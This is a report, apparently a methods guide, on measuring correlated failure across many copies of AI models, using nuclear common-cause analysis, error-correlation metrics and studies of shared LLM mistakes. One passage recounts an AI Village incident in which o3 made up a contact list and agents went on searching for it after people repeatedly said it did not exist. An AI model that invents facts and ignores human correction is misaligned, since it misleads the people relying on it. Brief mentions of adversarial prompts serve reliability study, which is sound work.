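# Methods for Assessing Common-Mode Failure Across Populations of AI Model Instances

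## What common-mode failure is, and why testing one instance misses it

Common-mode failure, which reliability engineers also call common-cause failure, occurs when several parts of a system fail from one shared cause within a stated period. The idea comes from the design of safety equipment, where engineers install two or three of the same device so that the others still work when one breaks. The spares help only if whatever breaks one device doesn't also break the others. AI has the same problem on a larger scale, because one model may run as thousands of copies at the same time, and every copy has the model's faults.

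Engineers came to worry about common-mode failure because it can make backup systems much less effective. Suppose a reactor has two shutdown systems, and each fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both systems fail once in a million times. If a tenth of each system's failures have a cause that disables both (engineers call this share the beta factor), both fail about once in 10,000 times, which is a hundred times as often.

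Watson and Edwards (1979) studied common-mode failures in the nuclear, aviation and chemical industries and reported that engineers generally had difficulty assessing how these failures affected the reliability of redundant safety systems. The main causes were errors in design and maintenance. A later *Technical Note* on the definition of common-cause failures, in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, reported them in virtually all complex technology that relies on redundancy, and criticized the term because it "means different things to different people". The problem is worse in software, because two copies of a program contain the same design error from the first day, whereas two pumps of the same make wear out at different times. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, surveyed research, standards and civil aircraft programmes and found no preferred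 way of protecting against such failures.

An instance is one running copy of a model together with its prompt, tools and task. A population is all the instances whose joint behaviour an assessment covers, whoever runs them. A demand is one occasion on which an instance must act correctly, such as one query or one task. A common shock is an event, such as a faulty update, that raises the failure probability of many instances at the same time. Common-mode failure in AI is the failure of several instances from one shared cause within a stated time window. The window matters because staff can repair a fault along the way if it disables a hundred instances on a hundred different days, but not if it disables them all in one minute.

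### A thousand instances

Suppose 1,000 instances each fail 1% of the time, and each round puts one demand to all of them at once. If they fail independently, the number of failures per round follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 and a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. Thirty or more failures would occur in fewer than one round in a million. If a single cause instead determines the outcome for every instance, all 1,000 fail in 1% of rounds and none fail in the rest. The mean is still 10, but the standard deviation is about 99.

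An evaluator who tests one instance on 10,000 demands will record about 100 failures whether instances fail independently or from a single shared cause. A longer test estimates the 1% failure rate more precisely, but it can't show whether instances fail together. That requires observing at least two instances in the same rounds. A given pair fails together once in 10,000 rounds if failures are independent, and once in 100 if they have a single shared cause.

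Comparing the separate scores of two different models does not help either. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) points to work by Black and colleagues on model multiplicity, the finding that many tasks admit several equally accurate models which give conflicting predictions for the same person. Two models with identical accuracy may therefore fail on the same cases or on quite different ones. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, put the general point in a sentence: "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". (An agent here is a language model with software that lets it carry out tasks.)

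Copies of one model do not always fail together. Suppose the 1,000 copies read 1,000 unrelated contracts. A copy fails when its contract contains a clause the model handles badly, and finding such a clause in one contract is no evidence that the next contains one. If the evaluator knows that the model fails on 1% of contracts of this kind, the failures are close to independent, and about 10 copies will fail, give or take 3. The failures are not fully independent because real inputs are seldom wholly unrelated. Contracts from one law firm, for instance, repeat the same clauses.

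But the evaluator rarely knows the rate exactly, and all the copies share it. Suppose the rate has a 90% chance of being 0.5% and a 10% chance of being 5.5%. The average is still 1%, but the number of failures will be near 5 or near 55, and rarely near 10. Chance in the individual contracts contributes about 10 to the variance, and uncertainty about the rate contributes 225.

| Case, for 1,000 instances | Average number failing | Standard deviation | Chance that 30 or more fail |
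|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures, rate known to be 1% | 10 | 3.1 | under one in a million |
| One cause settles the outcome for all | 10 | 99.5 | 1% |
| Unrelated inputs, rate either 0.5% or 5.5% | 10 | 15.3 | about 10% |

A larger population does not reduce the uncertainty about the failure rate. With 100,000 instances, chance variation at a known rate of 1% falls to about 0.03% of the population, but uncertainty about the rate still contributes 1.5%. Nuclear risk analysts use the term "state-of-knowledge correlation" when several estimates rest on the same uncertain information, and EPRI, an electricity industry research institute, covers it in its guidance on uncertain parameters.

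Testing a single instance does reduce this part of the risk. On 10,000 contracts, the lower rate would produce about 50 failures and the higher about 550, so the test could easily tell them apart. But the estimate holds only for contracts like those in the test. If the work changes after deployment, the estimate becomes wrong for all the copies at once.

### Three routes to joint failure

Many instances can fail together because they all receive the same input, or inputs that share a troublesome feature. Reid and colleagues list a single adversarial prompt (one designed to cause an error), an edge case and a novel scenario as possible triggers, and call the result monoculture collapse. They illustrate it with a hypothetical bank that uses five variants of one base model as agents to detect fraud. Fraudsters find a wording that the base model misclassifies. All five agents pass the transactions,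 and the system reports high confidence because they agree. This agreement does further harm because the bank's staff would normally take it as a reason to stop looking.

A change in a shared component can make instances fail together even when their tasks and inputs have nothing in common. For example, a provider may replace the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), an operator may edit a prompt that every instance uses, or a data feed may start to return wrong values. Such changes are the AI counterpart of the maintenance errors in the older engineering data. They undermine single-instance testing because a test result that was accurate before the change may no longer hold after it.

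Contagion is the spread of failure from one instance to another. In another of Reid and colleagues' invented examples, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" in a chart as "105K units". A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books the lorries. Only the forecasting agent made an error of its own. The others relied on its output, and could have done so even if each had run on a different model. Reid and colleagues also describe conformity bias, in which agents repeat and strengthen one another's mistaken claims until the group agrees on something no member had much confidence in at the start.

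In principle, evaluators can separate contagion from a shared cause by isolating the instances from one another and running them again, since only failures from a common input or component will remain. In a working system, however, contagion and shared causes can reinforce each other. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of language-model agents in financial markets, argues that research on shared algorithms has mostly looked at one-off decisions. In a market, agents with correlated errors repeatedly change the state they all respond to, so the errors can compound over time. A joint test on a single round of demands would miss this compounding, just as a test of one instance misses the correlation.

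### Copies, and different models with a common ancestry

Copies of one model have identical weights. They can still give different answers, since their prompts, tools and conversation histories differ and most systems pick each word with some randomness, but no copy has knowledge or training that another lacks. Giving the copies different roles changes little. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system with 21 agents that build portfolios by different methods, and one more that acts as chief investment officer. It warns that if all of them use one base model, correlated errors could turn apparent diversification into "a single hidden bet". The warning applies only to the layer where language models judge the results, because the agents build the portfolios using fixed mathematical procedures that differ from each other.

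Models from different companies are a weaker case of the same thing. Reid and colleagues note that these models often have similar architectures, overlapping training data (such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages) and similar optimisation methods. *Monoculture Robust Learning* attributes the component-sharing hypothesis to Bommasani and colleagues (2022). Under this hypothesis, separate systems shut out the same people because many of them use the same foundation model or training data. Models may also become similar without common ancestry. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* cites an argument that models grow more alike internally as they get larger, because they converge on one statistical picture of the world.

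In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) gave 38 language models ten sets of benchmark questions, five times each. For each of the 703 possible pairs of models, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer, then subtracted the agreement expected from the models' error rates and from some wrong answers being more tempting than others. On the resulting scale, 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. They also measured how similar the models' writing was by how much space a program saved when compressing two models' answers together, after adjusting for the mix of characters. Shared errors averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for those with the least similar. Even the least similar pairs therefore made the same errors more often than chance would produce, on average, though far less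 often than perfect copies would.

Models with less similar writing tended to share fewer errors on all ten benchmarks, but the statistical interval excluded zero on only four. The benchmarks were also plain question-and-answer tests, without the tools and instructions that deployed agents have. The results give good reason not to treat two companies' models as independent, but an assessor could not apply the figures to a population of deployed agents.

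### Kleinberg and Raghavan's result

People who worry about shared algorithms usually compare them to a field planted with one crop, which does well until the wrong pest arrives. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can cause harm even without a sudden shock of this kind.

In one model, two firms take turns, in random order, to hire one person each from the same list of candidates. A firm can rank the candidates by its own judgement, which is independent of the other firm's, or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the candidate the algorithm ranked second. If it had ranked the candidates itself, it would have had an independent opinion about who was best.

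The theorem needs two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first name on either must be worth more on average than the second name on the same ranking. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. At some level of accuracy, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm is indifferent between the algorithm and its own judgement. If both firms use the algorithm at that level, the total value of their hires equals the value of a first hire made with a firm's own ranking plus the value of a second hire made with a firm's own ranking after a rival has used the algorithm. If that rival had relied on its own less accurate judgement instead, better candidates would remain for the second firm, so the total is higher when neither firm uses the algorithm. When the algorithm is slightly more accurate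 than this, each firm strictly prefers it whatever the other does, although the two together would be better off without it.

The loss from sharing an algorithm can be small. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's (2021) example with three candidates, it is about 4%, and with three firms and four candidates, the average value per firm falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. Under the Plackett-Luce model, a standard model of ranking errors, sharing has no effect. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) call the 2021 gap modest and conditional, and cite later work in which firms choose freely among ranking tools and the best possible total is at most twice what they achieve. They add that a single algorithm could combine the judgements of many, and in their simulations such a combination did slightly better than separate algorithms.

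These replies settle less about common-mode failure than they seem to. Limiting the average loss does not limit how many instances can fail on the same day, and an algorithm that combines many opinions is still one component that every user depends on. The 2021 theorem is about the quality of ordinary decisions and does not give a probability of joint failure.

Hedden and Raghavan argue that when the number of jobs is fixed, a shared hiring algorithm leaves no more people without work than separate algorithms would, because the runner-up at one firm is the top remaining candidate at the next. The usual complaint, that a shared algorithm locks the same applicants out everywhere, does apply if every firm accepts anyone above a fixed score, since one mistaken low score then excludes an applicant from all of them. An assessor therefore has to know how the outputs will be used before counting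 failures, because the same error is a joint failure in the second case and may do the applicant no harm in the first.

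## Setting the scope: instances, failure events and shared components

An assessor has to fix four definitions before testing anything:

1. The population: which instances count, who runs them and what work they do.
2. The failure event: what an instance has to get wrong, and how many such errors make it count as failed.
3. The time window: usually the time staff would need to notice a fault and stop it, or the time before the harm becomes hard to undo.
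4. The failing share that would count as systemic harm, meaning harm too widespread for the organisations involved to absorb with their usual reserves.

It is best to set the failing share before seeing any results, because afterwards it is tempting to pick a figure that the population already meets.

In a hypothetical group of 40 insurers, each runs 50 claims-handling agents, for a total of 2,000. Twenty-four insurers use Model A and 16 use Model B. All 40 buy the same safety filter, which removes harmful or forbidden material before the model receives it, and the same document reader, which turns scanned forms into text. Each agent handles about 40 valid claims a day and should pay all of them.

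A regulator would take all 2,000 agents as the population. A single insurer might take only its own 50, which all run on one model, so it gets no protection from other insurers using a different model.

The failure event is the wrongful rejection of a valid claim. Suppose each agent normally rejects 1% of valid claims by mistake. If an agent counted as failed after one mistake in a day, about 660 of the 2,000 would fail on an ordinary day even if their errors were independent, which would make a real common-mode failure harder to detect. With a threshold of four mistakes a day, only one or two would fail. The window is one day because the insurers post rejection letters overnight, and some claimants who receive one never appeal. If reserve staff and the contract adjusters insurers hire after storms could take over from 1,300 agents, harm would become systemic when more than 1,300 agents,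 or 65%, failed on the same day.

### The inventory of shared components

The assessor next lists everything the instances share, with versions and dates, because two insurers may both use Model A but run different releases.

| Component | What to record | How it could cause joint failure |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Model name, exact version, date of last change | Every copy misreads the same policy clause |
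| Fine-tuning data (used to train a model further for one task) | Source, and who else bought it | Mislabelled examples teach two models the same mistake |
| System prompt (an agent's standing instructions) | Full text and any template behind it | Many operators copy a template with an outdated rule |
| Agent software | Product and version | A bug drops the last page of long files |
| Tools | Author and operator of each | A price lookup returns zero for every car part |
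| Safety filters | Supplier, version, current rules | The filter removes evidence that the agents need |
| Retrieval sources | Databases, shared files, data feeds | One false record misleads every agent that reads it |
| Hosting | Cloud provider and region | An outage stops every agent in the region |
| Update channel | Who can make changes, and how many instances they reach at once | A faulty update reaches everyone within minutes |

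Tools with different owners may still have a common origin. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute on tools that agents reach through MCP, a standard for connecting models to outside software. The proportion of these tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later, and coding agents wrote most of the tools with such signs. If one coding model makes a characteristic mistake, that mistake could appear in tools from many suppliers, and the ownership column of an inventory would not reveal it.

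Shared files are also easy to overlook. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies work in one digital environment. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 made up a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file named after the list in the shared file system, and other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The failure spread by contagion, and using models from different companies did not prevent it because they all read the same files.

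### Causes, coupling factors and defences

An inventory shows what instances share, but not how the shared parts could make them fail. NUREG/CR-5485, a 1998 US nuclear guideline, gives a way to work this out before applying its numerical models. The analyst first separates the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor, which lets that cause affect more than one component. Several of the guideline's examples of coupling factors have counterparts in AI. Design corresponds to the weights and training data, hardware to hosting, and function to the task and prompt. Installation corresponds to how operators set up the agent software, maintenance to the update channel, and environment to the inputs and retrieval sources.

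Suppose the insurers' filter supplier issues an update with a rule that wrongly deletes photographs of injuries as violent content. The root cause is the faulty rule. The coupling factor is that all 40 insurers use the filter and receive its updates on the same day. The distinction is useful because the two have different remedies. The supplier can correct the rule, but the insurers would still be exposed to the supplier's next mistake unless some of them switched filters or took updates later.

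*An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts common-cause failure analysis to software in nuclear control systems. In this account, software fails when operating conditions activate a hidden defect, so a common-cause failure needs both a shared defect and a shared trigger. For example, a maintenance procedure that shuts down half of a system exposes only the active half to the trigger. A provider that updates a tenth of its instances at a time gets similar protection, provided someone checks the first tenth before updating the rest.

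Next the analyst looks for defences, which either prevent the cause or weaken the coupling. The checklist that Shorthill and colleagues adapted includes diversity, physical separation, testing and safety culture. For software, they replaced physical separation with how similar the components' inputs are. Putting two pumps in different rooms keeps one fire from disabling both, but two copies of a program will fail on the same input wherever they run. The insurers could use filters from two suppliers, stagger updates, or have staff check a sample of rejections before the letters go out. A defence can also be a coupling factor, as the safety filter is here.

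### Drawing the groups

The last qualitative step is to group components that a single cause could affect. Nuclear analysts call the result a common-cause component group. According to a later report by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, the guideline defines such a group as components that are usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Manufacturer is only one of these similarities, and an assessor who groups the insurers' agents by model vendor alone ends up with very different groups from one who also counts the filter.

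| Components counted | Groups | Largest group | Could one cause pass the 65% mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models only | Model A: 1,200; Model B: 800 | 1,200 (60%) | No |
| Models and safety filter | Model A: 1,200; Model B: 800; filter: 2,000 | 2,000 (100%) | Yes |
| Models, filter and document reader | Model A: 1,200; Model B: 800; filter: 2,000; reader: 2,000 | 2,000 (100%) | Yes, by two routes |

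The faulty filter update would affect all 2,000 agents. Grouping the agents by model would miss this, because it puts the worst fault in a single component at 1,200 agents out of action, which the reserve staff could handle. If a quarter of valid claims depend on photographs of injuries, each agent wrongly rejects about 10 claims on the first day because the photographs are missing, and nearly all 2,000 agents pass the threshold of four. Neither model has changed, so a test that bypassed the filter would not detect the fault.

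A cause that acts through a shared component can make at most the whole group that shares it fail, and many causes affect fewer members. For example, if the document reader misreads a form that only three insurers use, at most 150 agents fail. An assessor should therefore write at least one plausible cause beside each group and estimate how many members it would affect. Without this step, every component that all instances share looks equally dangerous.

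Each agent in the example belongs to three groups: one for its model, one for the filter and one for the reader. Such overlap is realistic, but it complicates the later calculations. Shorthill and colleagues describe three components that share procedures, two of which also share a location. Conventional models can then give two different probabilities for the joint failure of the same pair, or count that failure twice. *Common-Cause Component Group Modeling Issues in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* lists membership in multiple groups among the problems that nuclear analysts have not settled. One workaround is to use the largest reasonable group and ignore the differences within it, but this would treat the insurers' two models as one.

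The NRC report warns that uncertainties in this kind of modelling can lead analysts to overestimate the potential for common-cause failure. It identifies two areas where the guidance needs revision: how to draw groups and how to treat failures that cross between reactor units. The insurers face a similar cross-unit problem because different companies' agents share the filter.

### Hidden and unknown ancestry

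Distillation (training one model on another's answers) can make a grouping wrong even when the assessor has listed every component correctly. Suppose Model B's developer trained it partly on Model A's answers and told no one. Model B may have picked up some of Model A's mistakes, such as a misreading of a common exclusion clause. All 2,000 agents would then belong in one group for that clause, even though the two models have different names, owners and weights, and replacing the shared filter would not correct the mistake.

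Developers often don't disclose their training data, so an assessor will sometimes have to write "unknown" in the inventory. The common mistake is to treat "unknown" as "independent" in later calculations. Reid and colleagues report a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models choosing at random among the wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Some of the excess may come from wrong answers that any model is likely to choose, but the result, like Tieman and Markou's, gives no support for assuming independence.

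A better approach is to work out the result under both assumptions. If the insurers replaced the shared filter and reader with separate products, the largest group would be 1,200 agents, assuming the models were unrelated. It could be 2,000 for some faults if one model had learned from the other. Those figures fall on opposite sides of the 65% mark, so the assessor would need to question the developers or test the two models together. If both figures fell below the mark, the missing information would matter much less.

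### What the Gradient Institute's reports cover

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, has published two reports on monoculture among agents. In the first, published in 2025, Reid and colleagues assume that one organisation controls every agent. They recommend checking whether the agents have the same base model, similar fine-tuning data or objectives, and similar prompts. These checks would group the insurers' agents correctly by model but would miss the filter and the document reader.

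The 2025 report also suggests measuring how much the agents' answers differ, how often the agents disagree, and how widely the answers spread (their entropy). Reid and colleagues warn that agents can appear more diverse than they are by expressing one idea in different words, while similar wording can hide different reasoning. To test their hypothetical fraud-detection system, they would give all five agents the same new kinds of fraud and look for confident agreement that the transactions are legitimate. This requires knowing the right answers, because agents can agree just as closely when they are all correct. The report leaves out the severity of failures, which depends on the deployment, so an assessor still has to decide what share of agents must fail for the failure to count as systemic.

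In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues extend the analysis to agents that work across organisations. They treat monoculture as a risk factor, a condition that makes failure more likely, and describe how it changes with the level of shared governance. Inside one organisation, monoculture results from design choices, and the organisation can audit which agents share a base model, fine-tuning data or prompting strategy. Between organisations that share rules, it arises incidentally because they buy from the same few providers, and none of them can observe it unless the rules require disclosure. In open environments, which have no shared rules, nobody can verify it. The insurers are in a similar position to organisations without a disclosure rule, because an insurer that uses Model A does not know that 23 others have made the same choice.

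Reid and colleagues also point out that no single participant can test the combined system, or observe patterns across the whole population from its own records. They propose joint testing and pooled monitoring. Where joint testing is impossible, they suggest that an organisation simulate the other agents, perhaps with copies of its own agents, though they acknowledge that this is less valid. Using copies is a particular problem when assessing common-mode failure, because it assumes the similarity that the assessor is trying to measure.

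The 2026 report concentrates on agents that interact, although it also covers agents that respond to the same signal and together disrupt a market. The filter could disable all the insurers' agents even if they never exchanged a message. The report's tables of risk factors list when monoculture arises and which failures it makes more likely, but they don't include the rate of joint failure or the number of agents that one fault would affect. The insurers could not work out that number from their own records, but the filter's supplier or a regulator with a register of suppliers could.

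## Choosing a metric for joint failure

Every measure of joint failure summarises the same table. Each row is a demand or a day, each column is an instance, and each cell contains 1 if the instance failed and 0 if it did not. For the insurers' regulator, the table would have a row for each day and 2,000 columns. Some metrics compare columns two at a time, and others count the failures in each row. Most published measurements compare columns, but only the row counts show how often more than 1,300 agents fail on the same day.

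### Comparing two models at a time

The most common pairwise metric is the correlation between two models' errors, ρ. If the models fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and both fail with probability p₁₂, then

ρ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose each of two models fails on 10% of demands. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1% of demands. If both fail on 5.5%, the correlation between their failures, ρ, is (0.055 − 0.01) / 0.09 = 0.5.

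A pair of models can have a high ρ and still seldom fail together, because ρ compares joint failures with what chance would produce. In September 2026, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how well language models judge which of two answers is better. On 400 pairs of answers, five small models with public weights were right 66% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 92% of the time, with a correlation of 0.56. Putting these averages into the formula shows that two of the small models would both be wrong on about 16% of the pairs, and two of the leading models on about 5%. Reporting ρ alone would make the leading models look like the worse choice, so an assessor should report p₁₂ next to it.

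Unequal error rates also lower the maximum possible ρ. If one model fails on 10% of demands and another on 30%, ρ cannot exceed about 0.51, even if the second model fails on every demand that the first does.

Two models that fail on the same question may still give different wrong answers, a difference that ρ ignores. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models' answers match when both are wrong, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Among 349 models on HuggingFace's leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if the models had picked wrong options at random. The 60% agreement mentioned earlier comes from 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies differed.

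This metric is a good way to look for undisclosed relationships between models. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. But unlike Tieman and Markou, they did not correct for wrong answers that any model is likely to choose.

Agreement on wrong answers also doesn't measure how often both models are wrong. Two models that fail together only once in a million demands could still give the same wrong answer every time. When only one wrong answer is possible, the metric is always 100%, as it is for the insurers' agents, whose only failure is to reject a valid claim.

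According to Kim and colleagues, the similarity measure in *Great Models Think Alike, and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) adjusts for the models' accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the probability each model gives to every option. Chance-adjusted measures generally take the form

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

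A simplified version without the probabilities shows what the adjustment does. Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and would share a wrong answer on another 0.3%, so they would agree on 81.3%. If they agree on 90% instead, the adjusted figure is (0.90 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. The probabilities add detail that final answers leave out. A model that gives 51% to the right answer and 49% to a wrong one is very similar to a model with those figures reversed, but a test of final answers would count one as right and the other as wrong.

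Like Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their measure suits benchmarks better than deployed agents, because an agent's task rarely has a fixed list of options. It can also understate joint failure. If two agents reject the same valid claim for different reasons, a measure that compares reasons counts this as a disagreement, even though both agents made the wrong decision.

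### The effective number of instances

The effective number, n_eff, turns an average correlation into a statement about a whole group. Take k instances that each fail with probability p. If they are independent, the variance of the failing share is p(1 − p)/k. If every pair has correlation ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)ρ. The effective number is how many independent instances would have this larger variance:

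n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

As k grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ and never passes it.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The correlations for the 36 pairs of models ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, with a mean of 0.391, so

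n_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18,

with a 95% interval of 2.07 to 2.31. At this correlation no number of further models would raise n_eff above about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%, whereas Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same error patterns reached about 94%.

Some items are harder than others, and this alone makes errors coincide. Kohli checked how much this mattered by shuffling each model's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar extent. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.06, so difficulty for people explains little of the original correlation. On items that divide people, the "error" may also be a reasonable minority opinion, but n_eff was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce the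 correlation. Pairs from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for the others, and the three most correlated pairs all paired models from different companies.

Errors are even more correlated across copies of one model. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, repeatedly asked one model the same questions and found a correlation of 0.80 between the errors in its answers, compared with 0.42 for six different models of similar accuracy. A correlation of 0.80 limits n_eff to 1.25, so a thousand copies voting on one question would provide little more evidence than one copy.

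The proper use of n_eff is to weigh evidence. Hossain and colleagues compared two ways of testing whether one set of answers was better than another, using their five small models with two prompts each as ten judges. The average correlation was 0.21 and n_eff was 3.5. On one type of question, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference in 79% of samples of 100 pairs of answers, while a test that counted each pair once did so in 52%.

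It is tempting to go further and treat n_eff as a real number of independent instances when estimating how often all of them fail. Kohli's nine models were wrong 32% of the time on average. If they behaved like 2.18 independent models, all would be wrong on about 0.325^2.18, or 8.6%, of the items. In fact all nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000, or 5.1%. (Independence among all nine would have produced fewer than one such item.)

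The error can be far larger in the other direction. Suppose 1,000 instances each have a 1% background failure rate, and a common shock with a probability of 0.1% per round makes them all fail. The correlation is then about 0.09 and n_eff is about 11. Eleven independent instances with this failure rate would almost never all fail in the same round, but here all 1,000 fail together in about one round in a thousand.

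An average correlation can also conceal groups of instances that tend to fail together. If ten instances form two groups of five, with a correlation of 0.6 within each group and −0.3 between the groups, the average is 0.10 and n_eff is 5.3. Hossain and colleagues produced something similar by changing the reference answers for a fifth of 2,000 questions. They chose questions on which the judges most swayed by the order of the answers already supported the less-preferred one. The correlation among votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and n_eff rose from 3.4 to 6.0. But only 79% of the decisions that at least three-quarters of the judges supported were correct, compared with 90% when the researchers changed the same number of reference answers by a rule unrelated to those judges. The test shows that n_eff can rise while reliability falls, but it doesn't show how common such groups are, because the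 researchers created the failure themselves.

### Why pairwise figures cannot fix the all-fail rate

The all-fail rate, W, is the share of demands on which every member of the population fails. For two instances W equals p₁₂, but for three or more, knowing the joint failure distribution of every pair is not enough to determine it.

Suppose three instances each fail half the time. In one case, the number of failures is always even (zero or two), and each of the four possible outcomes has probability 1/4. In another, the number is always odd (one or three), again with four equally likely outcomes.

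| Number failing | Always even | Always odd | Fully independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |
| One | 0 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| Two | 3/4 | 0 | 3/8 |
| All three (W) | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

In all three worlds, each instance fails half the time and any two fail together a quarter of the time, as independent instances would. Every pairwise correlation is therefore 0, and n_eff is 3. But the three instances never all fail together in the first world, and they do so on a quarter of demands in the second. In both of these worlds, the results of any two instances determine the third, so the dependence appears only when all three are examined together.

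The problem gets worse as the number of instances grows. A full description of three instances needs seven probabilities, and the individual and pairwise failure rates supply six. For 67 instances, those rates supply 2,278 numbers, but a full description needs more than 10²⁰. Chen states the general result for three or more models and presents it as a standard fact of probability theory. Pairwise rates do set an upper limit on W, which can't be greater than the joint failure rate of any one pair. To estimate W itself, an assessor has to assume something about how larger groups fail.

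### The all-fail rate of 67 models

Chen's study shows how wrong such an assumption can be for real models. It covers 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from the leading systems of mid-2026 to small open models. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics questions, so W is 5.2%, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%.

Chen then predicted W from the correlations alone, using a single-factor Gaussian copula. It assumes that each model has a hidden score on every question, which is the sum of a part common to all models and a part of its own, both following a bell curve. The model is wrong when its score falls below a cut-off. The prediction was 2.1%, so the observed rate was about 2.5 times as high, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4. A second version gave each of the 2,211 pairs its own correlation and predicted 2.3%. Chen had to lower the average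 correlation from 0.78 to 0.74 to make the correlations consistent with one another, which makes the gap between the predicted and observed rates look slightly larger than it is. A different formula, which makes extreme joint failures more likely, predicted 2.6%.

An assessor who repeats this calculation needs the correlation between the hidden scores, which was 0.78. The correlation between the recorded errors, the ρ of the formula above, was 0.53, because reducing a score to right or wrong discards information. Putting 0.53 into the model gives a prediction of 0.16% and makes the true rate look 32 times too high. Chen made this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis and warns others about it.

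The gap also depends on the number of models. Chen drew random subsets of each size and repeated the comparison. For two models the prediction matched the observed rate, as it must, and the ratio then rose steadily to about 2.5 for all 67. A simple common-shock model explains why. Let π be the probability of a question that defeats every model, and suppose that on all other questions each model fails independently with probability a. Then for m models

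W = π + (1 − π)aᵐ.

As m grows, the second term vanishes and W approaches π. But the prediction from hidden scores keeps falling towards zero, because with enough models one of them nearly always has a good enough score of its own. Extrapolation from pairs becomes less accurate the further it goes, and someone assessing thousands of instances would be extrapolating much further than Chen did.

Chen repeated the measurement with 67 models on the harder mathematics set, 18 on programming problems and 52 on the multiple-choice version of GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

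| Test | All models wrong | W, with 95% interval | Observed ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1) | 2.5 |
| MATH-Hard | 13 of 298 | 4.4% (2.3–7.3) | 8.3 |
| Programming contests | 5 of 63 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6) | 3.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond, multiple choice | 0 of 130 | 0% (up to 3) | – |
| GPQA-Diamond, free response | 10 of 79 | 12.7% (6.2–22.0) | – |

The models' correlation was lower on MATH-Hard, which made the prediction very small and raised the ratio to 8.3. At the MATH-500 correlation, the ratio would be 3.3, so the 8.3 does not mean that joint failure was worse on MATH-Hard.

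The last two rows matter most for anyone who plans to use existing benchmarks. Chen tested the same models on the same science questions with and without answer options. When the models had to write their own answers, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and the all-fail rate rose from zero to 12.7%. Guessing probably accounts for much of the difference. If 52 models pick at random among four options, the chance that all of them miss the right one is less than one in a million. A multiple-choice test can therefore hide questions that no model can answer, and deployed agents seldom choose from a list. Kohli's 51 items show that a test with fixed options can still produce joint failures, at least with nine models and questions that people find ambiguous.

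The study has one author and the counts are small. On MATH-500 the hidden-score model predicts about 7 all-wrong questions and Chen observed 17, so the main finding depends on about ten questions. A wrong answer in the answer key, or a correct answer that the grading program cannot read, would look exactly like a failure of all 67 models. An earlier grading program had understated one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points, and Chen regraded everything after finding the fault. The five language models that graded the free-response answers mostly agreed, but the work on judges above shows that such agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Someone should read the 17 questions and the 10 by hand before anyone relies on the exact ratios. The mathematical point about pairs does not depend on those ratios.

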